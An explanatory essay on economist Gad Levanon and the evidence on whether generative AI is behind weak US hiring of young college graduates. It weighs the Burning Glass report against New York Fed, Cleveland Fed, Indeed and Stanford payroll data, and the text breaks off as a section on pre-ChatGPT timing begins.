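# Gad Levanon on whether generative AI is behind weak hiring of young college graduates

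## The job market for new graduates before July 2025

Gad Levanon is chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a US research organisation that studies jobs, skills and careers. He has written at length about why recent US college graduates struggle to find a first professional job, and how much of the problem is due to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text and code on request. In the July 2025 report *No Country for Young Grads*, he argued that AI contributes, along with a surplus of graduates and employers' habit of running small, experienced teams. The College Fix's *Job market for recent college grads ‘deteriorating rapidly,’ new report finds* highlighted two of these causes, a "graduate glut" and the loss of junior work to AI.

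Levanon came to the question as a forecaster of the whole labour market. His Burning Glass Institute staff profile, *Gad Levanon*, says he founded the Labor Market Institute at the Conference Board, a business research group, and led its Help Wanted OnLine programme, which counts online job advertisements. He spent 18 years at the Conference Board and moved to the Burning Glass Institute in about 2022, according to *Gad Levanon on What GenAI Means for Jobs in the Future*, a podcast interview from the Society for Human Resource Management.

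### The measures

The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. Someone who stops looking is no longer counted. The US figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of households. The New York Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, has data on the labour market for recent graduates going back to 1990. It defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. As the economist Paul Krugman pointed out, many of them have already been working for a while, so their unemployment rate probably understates how hard it is to find a first job.

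Graduates are counted as underemployed if they work in a job that does not require a bachelor's degree. The New York Fed identifies those jobs with the help of a federal questionnaire about the education each occupation needs, and it found that 41.2% of recent graduates were underemployed in March 2025. The Burning Glass Institute compared the online career histories of tens of millions of graduates with census data and found that 52% were underemployed a year after graduation and 45% a decade after, as Columbia News Service's *New Graduates Face Tightening Job Market Amid Trump Tariff Policies* (2025) reported. Both estimates can be right because each Burning Glass figure covers a single point in a career, while the New York Fed's covers a six-year age band.

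Job postings measure what employers are looking for. Postings data are available quickly, but a posting may not lead to a hire, and researchers define "entry-level" differently, usually with a cutoff of up to about three years of experience.

An AI exposure score rates the extent to which AI could do an occupation's tasks. Burning Glass Institute and SHRM's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Workforce*, which Levanon wrote in February 2024, explains how his team built theirs. They took data linking common AI applications to the abilities jobs require, added up the exposure of every ability in an occupation, and scaled the sum by the total weight of those abilities. In a second method, they used AI tools to sort tasks into low, medium and high risk based on physical presence, the consequences of an error, mental difficulty and the need for cultural nuance. Lawyers, accountants and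 programmers were rated highly exposed, and building workers hardly exposed at all. Neither method measures job losses, so a high score is equally consistent with AI shrinking an occupation or making its workers more valuable.

### How recent graduates lost their advantage

Through the 1990s and early 2000s, recent graduates typically had a lower unemployment rate than workers as a whole, and a much lower one than people their age without a degree. In June 2010, after the financial crisis, unemployment was 7.1% among recent graduates and 16.2% among people their age without a degree, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *College degrees losing edge as graduates find splintered, weaker US job market* (2024).

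Sources using the same New York Fed series disagree about when recent graduates lost their unemployment advantage over all workers. Ma (2025), in *Gen Z job crisis*, puts the first crossing in December 2014, when the rate was 5.6% for recent graduates and 5.5% for all workers. The two rates then traded places for several years. Mark Skinner, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, dates the lasting crossing to October 2018, while Ma places it in the pandemic and says the gap widened from early 2022. The dates differ partly because a source can date the first crossing, the start of an unbroken run, or the start of a visible gap. The rates were also so close before 2020 that a small change in smoothing could move the start of an unbroken run by a year or more. By any of these dates, recent graduates had lost their advantage before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

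The rise steepened later, with the unemployment rate for recent graduates climbing from 4.4% in January 2024 to 5.8% in March 2025. The American Action Forum noted that this was the highest rate since October 2013, excluding the pandemic. The rate for all workers was then 4.2%. Marketplace's *Overeducated and underemployed* (2025) called the 1.6-point gap the largest in over 30 years, apart from a spike in 2021. By June, on Ma's figures, the rates were 4.8% and 4.0%. The gap had halved in three months, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on a single reading.

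"All workers" is also an imperfect comparison group, because it has been ageing. Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, used CPS records to compare people aged 22 to 27 with and without a four-year degree. The graduates' unemployment advantage shrank from 3.8 percentage points in 2006 to 2.4 in 2019 and 1.9 in the first half of 2025. Most of the decline came before 2019, and the gap held steady from 2023 to 2025, when generative AI improved fastest.

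Waldron doubts that graduates lost much at all. Young people without degrees increasingly left the labour force and so stopped counting as unemployed, which made their unemployment rate look better than their situation. The share of graduates with a job was 10.6 points higher than the share of non-graduates in 2006 and 10.7 points higher in 2025. This is a good reason to distrust the narrowing unemployment gap as a sign of graduate distress. It is a weaker argument against recent harm, because a slump that hits both groups equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. The choice of dates also matters. S&P Global Market Intelligence found that the graduate unemployment rate rose by nearly 1.3 points in the two years to September 2024, while the rate for young people without degrees hardly changed.

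The Cleveland Fed's *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (2025) compares college graduates aged 22 to 27 with high school graduates of the same age. From 1976 to 2000, 47.0% of unemployed college graduates left unemployment in an average month, against 41.2% of the high school group. In the year to June 2025, the figures were 37.1% for college graduates and 41.5% for the high school group. Young college graduates now take longer to find a job, but they become unemployed at almost the same rate as before (1.9% a month, against 1.8% in the earlier period). Their job-finding rate has been falling since about 2000, and the Cleveland Fed economists conclude that AI cannot explain a decline that old, though they say it may be affecting some people's prospects now.

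### Five explanations and what each predicts

The slow decline since 2000 and the sharp rise after 2022 may well have different causes. The table lists the main possible causes of the recent rise, with the pattern each would produce if it were the chief cause.

| Explanation | Who should suffer most | When it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Applicants of any age in industries that depend on cheap capital, such as tech | From 2022, easing as rates come down |
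| Unwinding of post-pandemic overhiring | Applicants to tech and professional services, above all at firms that had grown fastest | From about 2022 until staff numbers return to normal |
| General hiring slowdown | Anyone without a job, with or without a degree, whatever the AI exposure of the work | Whenever hiring falls, even if layoffs stay low |
| More graduates | New degree holders, especially in the majors that grew fastest | Gradually, over decades |
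| AI | Beginners in exposed occupations, while experienced colleagues keep their jobs | After November 2022, growing as firms adopt the tools |

By November 2024, economists had explained the problem without citing AI. Julia Pollak of the job site ZipRecruiter told S&P Global Market Intelligence that more degree holders were competing for a set of suitable jobs that tight monetary policy and low turnover had temporarily shrunk. Luke Pardue of the Aspen Institute, a policy research organisation, pointed to professional-services firms that had hired too many people early in the recovery and still had more staff than they needed. Economists call a market with low turnover a low-hire, low-fire market. People with jobs are fairly safe in such a market, but people without one have to wait, which is close to the pattern in the Cleveland figures.

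The number of Americans with a bachelor's degree or more rose 80%, from 47.2 million in 2001 to 85 million in 2021, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, while the labour force grew by less than 13%. The share of Indeed job postings that required a degree fell from 20.4% to 17.8% in about five years. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, said a manufacturer had received about 90 applications for a $50,000 finance job but might get only one for a production supervisor's job at twice the pay. But the supply of graduates grows too slowly to explain a jump of 1.4 points in 14 months on its own.

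Timing does little to distinguish the other explanations. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, tech firms started cutting staff the same year, and ChatGPT appeared that November. The explanations also overlap by industry, since tech is sensitive to interest rates, overhired, is highly exposed to AI, and had a growing supply of computer science students. Four of the five explanations therefore predict a fall in junior programming jobs, and the general slowdown does not rule it out. Comparing age groups within an occupation is a sharper test, because high interest rates give a firm no obvious reason to keep its senior programmers but turn away junior ones. That test is also flawed, however, because a firm that freezes hiring for any reason will keep its older staff and take on no young ones.

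The blogger Timothy Taylor, at the Conversable Economist, adds two possible causes that would also affect young workers. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise, and pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates with weaker skills. Paul Donovan, chief economist of the bank UBS, objected that AI was unlikely to harm only young Americans. Ma quotes him on record low unemployment among young workers in the euro area and a falling rate in Britain. This comparison is evidence against AI as the main cause only to the extent that firms abroad had adopted the tools as quickly.

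### What Levanon had written by then

In a 2024 report with SHRM, Levanon forecast slower hiring. He expected AI to raise output per worker faster than demand for firms' products grew, leaving firms with more staff than they needed. Firms would then cut back, which would lower payroll costs and raise profits. Competition would then push prices down, households would buy more, and hiring would recover "at least somewhat". Levanon thought this sequence might take a decade or more.

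In the cutting-back phase, Levanon told SHRM's interviewer, a firm can "simply stop hiring" and shrink as workers leave, without dismissing anyone. This hurts young people without adding to layoff statistics. He supported this with a comparison of occupations between 2006 and 2021, in which the workforce aged faster in occupations that shrank. He expected white-collar jobs with many young workers to follow the same pattern, but said he had not yet seen major layoffs due to generative AI alone. The age pattern is evidence of how occupations shrink, whatever the cause. Because the data predate ChatGPT, they cannot show that AI had started the process.

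Levanon gave AI a smaller role in his other writing from 2024. *Soft Landing Outlook* (Levanon, 2024) was mostly about inflation and mentioned AI as something that might hold prices down by 2025. He cited a government survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from about 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, with 18.1% in the information sector. Such low shares are weak evidence that AI caused a national rise in graduate unemployment, although a count of firms doesn't show how many workers they employ. He also noticed that announced job cuts were rising in tech and finance, the two sectors most exposed to generative AI, and suggested that either firms were embracing the technology or tech firms were moving money into AI projects and away from everything else. In *Labor Shortages* (Levanon, 2024), a set of slides for a meeting of business economists, he was blunter about the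 long run, writing that "Generative AI will eliminate many office jobs." The slides listed productivity, followed by a question mark, as the reason for slow job growth in tech.

By August 2024, unemployment had risen from 3.5% to 4.3% in a year. In *Labor Market Outlook August 2024*, Levanon and Berger (2024) saw the labour market cooling without a recession. The Burning Glass Institute's summary attributes part of the cooling to supply: immigration, more people looking for work, and higher productivity. Permanent layoffs were stable, and most of the added unemployment came from people re-entering the labour market. Wage growth was slowing mainly in highly educated sectors, whereas in April Levanon had found the slowdown mainly in jobs that need no degree. Levanon and Berger warned that recession risk would keep rising unless monetary policy changed. Levanon's forecasting record is mixed.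 His November 2022 outlook said a recession was not far off, but none came.

In *Is Productivity Accelerating?*, an essay from about the same time, Levanon tried to explain why US output per hour had jumped. He listed six factors, with investment in software and research first and generative AI last, and wrote that nobody could yet quantify generative AI's effect. He expected it to become the main driver beyond the next two or three years.

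In *How Changing College Majors Are Reshaping the Future Workforce*, Levanon and Stern used a large census survey to compare the majors of US-born graduates aged 22 to 24 in 2018 and 2023. The share with a computer science major rose by 52%. To estimate the effect on the supply of workers, they changed only the mix of majors and assumed that each major would lead to the same occupations as it did for graduates aged 30 to 32 in 2023. The supply of software developers came out 20.5% higher. The estimate deliberately leaves out demand, which had fallen. In late 2024, Indeed's postings for software developers were 32% below their pre-pandemic level. More supply and fewer postings are enough to make a bad market for young programmers, whatever caused the drop in postings. Skinner reports New York Fed figures for 2024 in which recent computer science graduates had an unemployment rate of 7.0%.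 The rate was at least 7.7% for anthropology and fine arts majors, which is hard to explain by coding tools alone.

### The first claims of an AI effect

In April 2025 the journalist Derek Thompson published *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market* in The Atlantic, with a subtitle about AI competing with college graduates. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Grads Need Not Apply*, Thompson offered three explanations: the lasting effects of the 2008 recession and Covid, a degree that no longer pays as well as it did, and AI. In *The Job Market for Young People Is Brutal*, Thompson (2026) admitted to having gone from yes to no, back to yes and back to no on whether AI was replacing young workers. Also in 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030, though this forecast was not evidence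 about the graduates then looking for work.

On 27 May, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics offered data to support the claim that AI was hurting graduate hiring. Its economist Matthew Martin put the unemployment rate of graduates aged 22 to 27 at close to 6% in April, averaged over three months. He told Axios, for its article *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work*, that this was "some of the first evidence" of AI eliminating entry-level office jobs. The firm's own summary, *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025), is more cautious than that headline. It attributes the rise primarily to a structural shift in tech hiring amid strong growth in the supply of labour, and partly to a return to normal after the post-pandemic surge. It mentions AI last, citing "signs" that it was displacing entry-level positions at higher rates. National unemployment rates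 don't separate the effects of these possible causes.

Some of the numbers that circulated with the claim were wrong or doubtful. Martin told CBS News that graduates' unemployment had risen above the national average for the first time in 45 years of data, but in the New York Fed's series it had already done so in December 2014. The Washington Informer quoted him as saying that new entrants, largely recent graduates, accounted for 85% of the rise in unemployment since mid-2023. CBS News reported instead that recent graduates accounted for 12% of "an 85% rise" in the national rate. The national rate had risen by well under one percentage point, so the 85 was most likely in hundredths of a point. If so, recent graduates, who make up 5% of the labour force, contributed 12% of the increase.

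## The July 2025 report and its case for a structural change

Two months after Oxford Economics linked graduate unemployment to AI, the Burning Glass Institute published a longer report, *No Country for Young Grads*. In it, Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues (2025) concluded that the forces reshaping entry-level work were structural and not cyclical, so a stronger economy would not bring the lost jobs back. Levanon wrote the report with Institute president Matt Sigelman, Mariano Mamertino, Mels de Zeeuw and Gwynn Guilford.

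The Institute's summary lists four drivers: an "expertise upheaval", in which AI takes over the simple tasks that junior staff used to learn from; a shift since the pandemic to lean staffing and risk-averse hiring; AI as an accelerant of these changes; and a graduate glut, in which the supply of degree holders grows faster than the number of jobs requiring a degree. MyPerfectResume, a résumé-writing service that publicised the report, also lists four, but it separates lean staffing from risk aversion and leaves out AI as an accelerant. AI therefore appears in two of the four drivers on the Institute's list but only one on MyPerfectResume's, and neither list includes an estimate of how much each driver contributed.

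Ticong (2025), in *AI Takes on Entry-Level Work, Leaving Millions of College Grads Without Jobs*, describes the part of the argument that doesn't depend on AI. During the pandemic, white-collar employers found that they could keep the business running with smaller, more experienced teams, and many never returned to their earlier staffing levels. They came to see training beginners as a risk, and they still preferred experienced workers after demand recovered. AI then made small teams easier to keep, because each worker could produce more. Ticong cites a Nielsen Norman Group study in which programmers with AI tools were 126% more productive. A gain of that size could let a firm manage with fewer programmers, but we can't tell from it whether the firm would drop the junior ones.

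The risk aversion dates from the "Great Resignation", the wave of quitting that peaked in March 2022, when employers risked training beginners who would then leave. It should have been fading by the time the report came out. Levanon and de Zeeuw estimated in *Who's Still Quitting?* that by July 2025 workers aged 16 to 24 were quitting at the lowest rate since December 2014.

### How the expertise upheaval would work

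For example, in consulting, one of the fields in the report, a firm hires a new graduate to look up market data, build simple spreadsheets, draft slides and send routine emails to the client. The graduate is slow and makes mistakes, but the work has some value and the labour is cheap. After two or three years, the graduate has become an experienced consultant who knows which numbers to distrust and what a client will accept.

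Suppose the firm then buys an AI tool that writes similar drafts in minutes. A senior consultant knows what a good draft looks like and can check the tool's work. The graduate's drafts are worth much less to the firm, but training the graduate costs as much as before. So the firm advertises for people with at least three years' experience. Levanon and colleagues call the result a "Flipped Pyramid", with a large senior staff above a small junior one. If most firms do this, they will eventually run short of experienced consultants, because few people will have had the chance to become one.

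The argument depends on whether checking an AI draft takes less time than supervising a beginner. It also depends on demand. If cheaper drafts lower the price of consulting, clients may order more of it, and the firm may need more graduates to meet clients and collect data.

The Institute developed its model of the structural change with Joseph Fuller and Michael Fenlon, according to On EdTech, a newsletter about education and technology. The model sorts occupations by how easily generative AI could take over beginners' basic tasks. This makes it a kind of AI exposure score, not evidence that employers have reorganised work in this way.

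### Unemployment as a difference-in-differences

The report's main unemployment figures cover people aged 20 to 24, who are closer to their first job search than the New York Fed's group of 22- to 27-year-olds. On EdTech reports that the unemployment rate of those with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 5.2% in 2018–19 to 6.2% in the two years to June 2025. The blogger da rattler (2025) writes in *Young college grads face rising unemployment, underemployment* that the rate held steady for young people with a high school diploma or an academic associate degree, a two-year qualification that often leads to a four-year college. It fell for those with a career-oriented associate degree.

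These figures allow a simple difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the graduates' change. With high school graduates as the comparison group, the sum is:

(6.2 − 5.2) − 0 = 1.0 percentage point

The difference is larger than 1.0 when the comparison is with the career-oriented associate group, because that group's figure fell. The subtraction removes anything that affected all young workers equally, such as a general recession. The remaining point is specific to young graduates and is the report's best evidence that a weak economy was not the only cause.

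The result depends heavily on the starting year. The University of Richmond's *What the Headlines Get Wrong about the Job Market for College Grads* (2025) starts from 2022 and shows unemployment rising by 1.3 points for recent graduates and 2.4 points for people without a degree. The same subtraction then gives −1.1 points, so unemployment rose less for graduates. Employers were unusually short of workers in 2022, especially for jobs that need no degree, so unemployment among people without degrees had more room to rise. Starting before the pandemic avoids this problem but includes the effects of everything else that changed after 2019. Waldron's figures for ages 22 to 27 give a difference of only 0.5 points between 2019 and the first half of 2025.

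The method also assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if nothing new had happened, but they had been converging for years. In Waldron's data, the graduates' advantage shrank by 1.4 points between 2006 and 2019, or about 0.11 points a year. At that pace, it would have shrunk by another 0.6 points in the five and a half years between the midpoints of the report's two periods. This estimate is rough because the age bands differ, but it suggests that the older trend could account for more than half of the one-point rise.

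Even the part that is new could have several causes. AI that does junior office work would raise unemployment among young college graduates and have little effect on high school graduates. So would a glut of degrees, or a slump confined to tech, finance and consulting, since those industries hire college graduates. All three would produce the same positive number. The comparison with career-oriented associate degrees is the most vulnerable to this problem, because many of those degrees lead to technical or health jobs, where demand stayed strong.

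Some of the publicity overstated the data. MyPerfectResume's *Gen Z Job Market Trends* put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at its highest level in decades, but the New York Fed's rate had been higher after the financial crisis.

### Layoffs

The College Fix quotes the report's finding that layoff rates for young college graduates "have nearly doubled" since before the pandemic. MyPerfectResume adds that in tech and finance the rates were higher for young graduates than for older ones. The near-doubling seems to conflict with the Cleveland Fed's finding that young graduates become unemployed at almost the same rate as they did in 1976–2000. But layoffs are only one way people become unemployed, and they were rare just before the pandemic, so both findings may be right.

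The government's survey of job turnover, JOLTS, has no breakdown by age or education, so anyone who wants a layoff rate for young graduates has to estimate it. Levanon and de Zeeuw do this by following people in the CPS from month to month, sorting job separations into quits, layoffs and cases they can't classify, and then adjusting the survey weights until the totals for each industry match JOLTS. They average the results over 12 months because figures for small groups are noisy.

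If layoffs of young graduates did double, that is not especially good evidence for the expertise upheaval. Firms that overhired in 2021 and 2022 would also dismiss their newest staff first, and tech and finance were among the industries most likely to have overhired.

### Entry-level postings

*Unemployment Rate Among Gen Z Grads Up Sharply*, a Recruiting Headlines article about the report, reports that the share of job postings asking for three years' experience or less fell between 2018 and 2024 from 43% to 28% in software development, from 35% to 22% in data analysis and from 41% to 26% in consulting. Total postings in these fields were flat or growing, and senior postings held steady. The article takes this as a sign that employers had changed their preferences, not just frozen hiring.

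The entry-level share of postings can fall without any loss of junior jobs. Suppose there were 100 software postings in 2018, 43 of them entry-level. If the total stays at 100, a share of 28% means 28 entry-level postings, a loss of about a third. But the share also falls to 28% if all 43 remain and the other postings rise from 57 to 111. A flat total therefore suggests that junior postings were lost. If senior postings also held steady, mid-level postings must have risen by 15. Some of those may be the same junior jobs with a higher experience requirement, which employers can easily impose when they have plenty of applicants.

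Other postings data don't show a flat total. In Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience requirements have tightened amid the tech hiring freeze* (2025), postings for standard and junior tech titles were 34% below their pre-pandemic level in early 2025, and those for senior and manager-level titles were 19% below. Starting from the report's 43% share, these declines would lower it to about 38%, only a third of the way to the report's 28%. Indeed sorted these postings by job title and the report used years of experience, so the categories don't match exactly, but the gap is large enough that the 28% figure needs support from a second source.

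Sources also differ on the experience cutoff. On EdTech quotes the report as describing postings that require "fewer than 3 years", while Recruiting Headlines includes those that require exactly three. Employers tend to ask for round numbers, so this difference could change how many postings count as junior. The report's wording is also milder than the publicity. It says the junior share "has dipped" while relative demand for senior staff has grown.

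Figures for 2018 and 2024 alone can't show when the decline began. Ticong says the report dates the steep fall to 2022 and finds it in business operations, project management and finance, among other exposed occupations. In Indeed's data, the share of tech postings asking for at least five years' experience rose from 37% in the second quarter of 2022 to 42% three years later. This shift was concentrated in tech and began in 2023, when the slump in tech postings was already well under way, so Indeed's researchers thought it could be related to AI. The timing suggests that the slump and the tougher requirements had partly separate causes. But the share of postings asking for two to four years' experience shrank, whereas the expertise upheaval should hit complete beginners hardest.

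The change has not reached every field. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that the entry-level, mid-level and senior shares in a selection of occupations were largely stable over seven years. It also found that highly exposed sectors tend to have fewer entry-level roles, but this does not show that the entry-level share in those sectors has fallen.

### Underemployment and the graduate glut

MyPerfectResume reports that 52% of the class of 2023 were underemployed a year after graduation. Ticong calls this a record and a "sharp reversal". But *Talent Disrupted* (Hanson, Salerno and colleagues, 2024), which the Institute published jointly with the Strada Institute for the Future of Work in February 2024, had already estimated 52% for graduates in general. Its data ended in 2022, so that estimate can't describe the class of 2023. Either the rate had not changed, or someone had attached the older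 figure to the class of 2023. In either case, 52% is high but isn't evidence of a recent rise.

High underemployment among recent graduates also predates generative AI. Salai (2026), in *Bipartisan Policy Center report finds U.S. higher education system failing the nation*, reports that half of those who earned a bachelor's degree between 2012 and 2021 were underemployed a year later. This is hard to reconcile with the Institute's claim that a degree has ceased to be a reliable path to professional work "for the first time in modern history".

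*Talent Disrupted* helps explain why a shortage of first jobs would matter. Of the graduates who started out underemployed, 73% were still underemployed ten years later. Of those who started in a college-level job, 79% still had one after five years. Among full-time workers aged 22 to 27 whose highest degree was a bachelor's, median pay was $60,000 for those in college-level jobs and $40,000 for the underemployed. Some of this persistence must reflect differences between the graduates themselves, not only their first jobs. Even so, graduates who don't start in a college-level job now may be worse off for a long time.

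The number of graduates counted as underemployed depends on which jobs count as college-level. *Talent Disrupted* treats a job as not requiring a degree if at least half of the people doing it don't have one, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *More Than Half Of Recent 4-Year College Grads Are Underemployed*. According to Burning Glass figures cited in Marketplace's *Why a college diploma no longer guarantees success* (2025), only 19% of executive assistants have a bachelor's degree, but 65% of advertisements for the job ask for one. A graduate who becomes an executive assistant is therefore underemployed by *Talent Disrupted*'s measure, but not by one based on job advertisements. The size of a graduate glut is uncertain for the same reason.

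Some summaries present the forecast that goes with the glut, 7 to 11 million by 2034, as a surplus of graduates over suitable jobs. Recruiting Headlines describes it as the number of additional college-educated Americans who will enter the labour force, and Sigelman told Marketplace that 10 million new graduates would join the workforce over the decade. This reading also fits the Institute's own projections. In *Shifting Demographic and Education Trends and Their Impact on the U.S. Workforce*, Levanon and Steemers expected the number of working-age degree holders to grow by 1% to 1.5% a year until at least 2035, which adds 10.5% to 16% over ten years. If the starting number is about 70 million, the increase is 7 to 11 million. That starting number is plausible because the 2021 total of 85 million included retired people.

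Levanon and Steemers began with the Census Bureau's low-immigration projection. For people over 30, they assumed that the number of degree holders in each age group would change over five years as it had between 2019 and 2024. For younger people, they kept the share with a degree constant after 2024. They did not forecast the number of jobs, so the 7 to 11 million would be a surplus only if the number of jobs requiring a degree did not grow. Levanon and Steemers wrote only of a "risk" of a surplus.

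*The US Economy Needs 5.25 Million Additional Workers with Education and Training* (2025), from the Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce, did estimate demand and came to the opposite conclusion. It projects a shortage through 2032, with 4.5 million of those workers needing at least a bachelor's degree. The Georgetown team stressed retirements, but Levanon and Steemers had already subtracted those and still found growth in the supply of graduates. The two forecasts therefore seem to differ mainly over how many jobs will need a degree, which depends partly on how AI affects office work.

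### The business cycle, interest rates and overhiring

Levanon and colleagues argue that the business cycle doesn't explain the weak hiring of young graduates, because less educated young people had a stable job market and the overall economy was doing well. These are good reasons to rule out an ordinary recession, but they don't rule out a slump in white-collar hiring. Levanon and de Zeeuw later found signs of one. In July 2025, the quit rate in computer and mathematical jobs was lower than in about 80% of months since 2001, while in installation and repair jobs it was higher than in about 87% of them. When experienced programmers stay in their jobs, fewer positions open up for others.

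Workers with PhDs had the lowest quit rates relative to their own history. Levanon and de Zeeuw admitted that more graduates, automation and choosier employers could not fully explain why people with advanced degrees were quitting even less than those with a bachelor's. A general slowdown in professional hiring would explain this more easily than a technology that mainly replaces beginners.

Interest rates are not among the four drivers, and none of the report's main findings separates their effect from AI's. MyPerfectResume says unemployment rose most in tech, business operations and finance, a pattern that higher interest rates could explain as well as AI could. A useful test would compare occupations exposed to AI in industries that are sensitive to interest rates with the same occupations in other industries.

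The report comes closest to an overhiring explanation in its account of lean staffing. But if firms learned to prefer small teams, junior hiring will stay low, whereas if they hired too many people, it should recover once they no longer have excess staff. The lean-staffing account is also hard to reconcile with the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, because firms that had just learned to manage with fewer people had little reason to hire so many. Johnson (2025), in a commentary on the report, treated overhiring as a separate cause, listing the "post-pandemic hiring binge" and economic uncertainty alongside AI.

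### The On EdTech critique

On EdTech accepts that new graduates face an exceptionally hard job market and that AI will probably change how people acquire expertise, but objects that this change "has not happened yet". Colleges that prepare for it could therefore overlook whatever is hurting their graduates now.

One of On EdTech's arguments is that the report's own chart shows the gap between young workers' unemployment rates growing from at least the late 2010s, before firms had generative AI. Another is that the report relies heavily on employer anecdotes, such as accounts of managers who avoid hiring Gen Z. This second criticism is only partly fair, because the unemployment and postings figures are not anecdotes. But those figures show only that junior workers' position worsened. To explain why, the report depends on employers' accounts and on exposure models, which, On EdTech points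 out, measure what AI could do. The models also leave out how slowly and unevenly firms adopt new tools, and they hold demand for each role constant.

The best reply is in the report's list of drivers. Levanon and colleagues call AI an accelerant of changes that were already under way, so a gap that opened before ChatGPT does not refute them. On EdTech objects mainly to blaming AI for the slump, which it distinguishes from seeing AI as an accelerant of an older trend. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the critique suggests, though the Institute invited the stronger reading by also naming an "AI-powered" upheaval as a separate driver.

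If AI is accelerating the older trend, that trend should have sped up after 2022. But in Waldron's unemployment figures, the graduates' advantage shrank slightly more slowly after 2019 than before. This is evidence against a broad acceleration, though a national average could hide a faster decline in a few occupations, such as programming.

Levanon has another answer to the point about slow adoption. In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, he says employers see no reason to train a graduate today because they expect AI to automate many jobs soon. Hiring could then fall before the tools can do the work. This would weaken On EdTech's argument that AI has not yet replaced enough junior staff to matter, but it can't explain the part of the decline that came before employers expected such automation.

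## How other economists tested the AI explanation

The July 2025 report compared young people with and without degrees, which can't isolate the effect of AI. Between August 2025 and mid-2026, several other economists instead compared occupations with high and low AI exposure. Some also compared younger and older workers in the same occupations.

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence for an AI effect comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at US firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using ratings made with the language model GPT-4, and split them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other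 three. The headline result is the ratio of the two:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the rest. Older workers had no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Separations in those jobs fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Levanon had described this pattern to SHRM in 2024, saying that a firm can shrink by no longer hiring. The decline was steepest in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, judging by records of the use of Anthropic's model Claude. Each standard deviation increase in such use went with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the effect faded with age. This result fits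 Levanon's expertise upheaval better than any other evidence in the study.

Levanon writes about graduates, but the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues covers young workers of any education, including customer service staff. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI halved, from 18 points to 9. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell by similar amounts regardless of exposure. That looks more like a general slump in graduate work than the effect of AI on particular jobs. But hardly any graduate occupations have low exposure, so the comparison is limited. AI may also be best at the textbook knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, so the 18-point and 9-point figures are best read as a range.

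ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed groups was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but 2.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large census survey. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services they nearly match, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Levanon writes about these industries, so the mismatch weakens his argument less than it weakens claims about the whole economy.

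### What adjusting for each firm can and cannot do

Higher interest rates and post-pandemic overhiring could produce the same gap if young people in exposed jobs tend to work at the firms that were hit hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month.

Suppose a software company that hired too many people in 2021 reduces its junior staff. If the numbers of young programmers and young equipment installers both fall by 10%, the method attributes the whole decline to the firm, and the exposure gap is zero. If the number of programmers falls by 28% and the number of installers by 10%, the ratio is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80, and the gap is 20%. Anything that affects all of a firm's young workers equally, such as expensive credit, a hiring freeze or a bad year, cancels out in the ratio.

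The 20% gap could still come from a shock to one kind of job rather than from AI. For example, companies may have overhired programmers in particular, or cancelled software projects when borrowing became expensive. A general hiring freeze could also hurt young workers more in occupations exposed to AI, because more people enter them after college, at 22 or later, and so depend on new openings at that age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that need no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, though the younger sample is small and volatile.

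The firm-adjusted estimates, which best answered the overhiring objection, have also become less reliable and are now among the study's weaker results. They produced the widely quoted declines of 13% and 16% in the 2025 versions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), that after they improved how they match job titles to occupations, these estimates still showed a decline but depended more on the details of the method. They now lead with a simpler estimate of 19%, which doesn't adjust for firms, so the three figures don't form a trend. On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

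A separate test adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, which only narrowed the gap from 17.9 points to 17.8. But the sensitivity scores are based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may not capture what happened to tech and consulting in 2022.

In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Fed also found that higher AI exposure went with larger employment declines only among younger workers. They thought this implied only a slight effect on total unemployment so far.

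### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The most direct challenge to the AI explanation is about timing. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used three datasets in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, first posted in January and revised in October.

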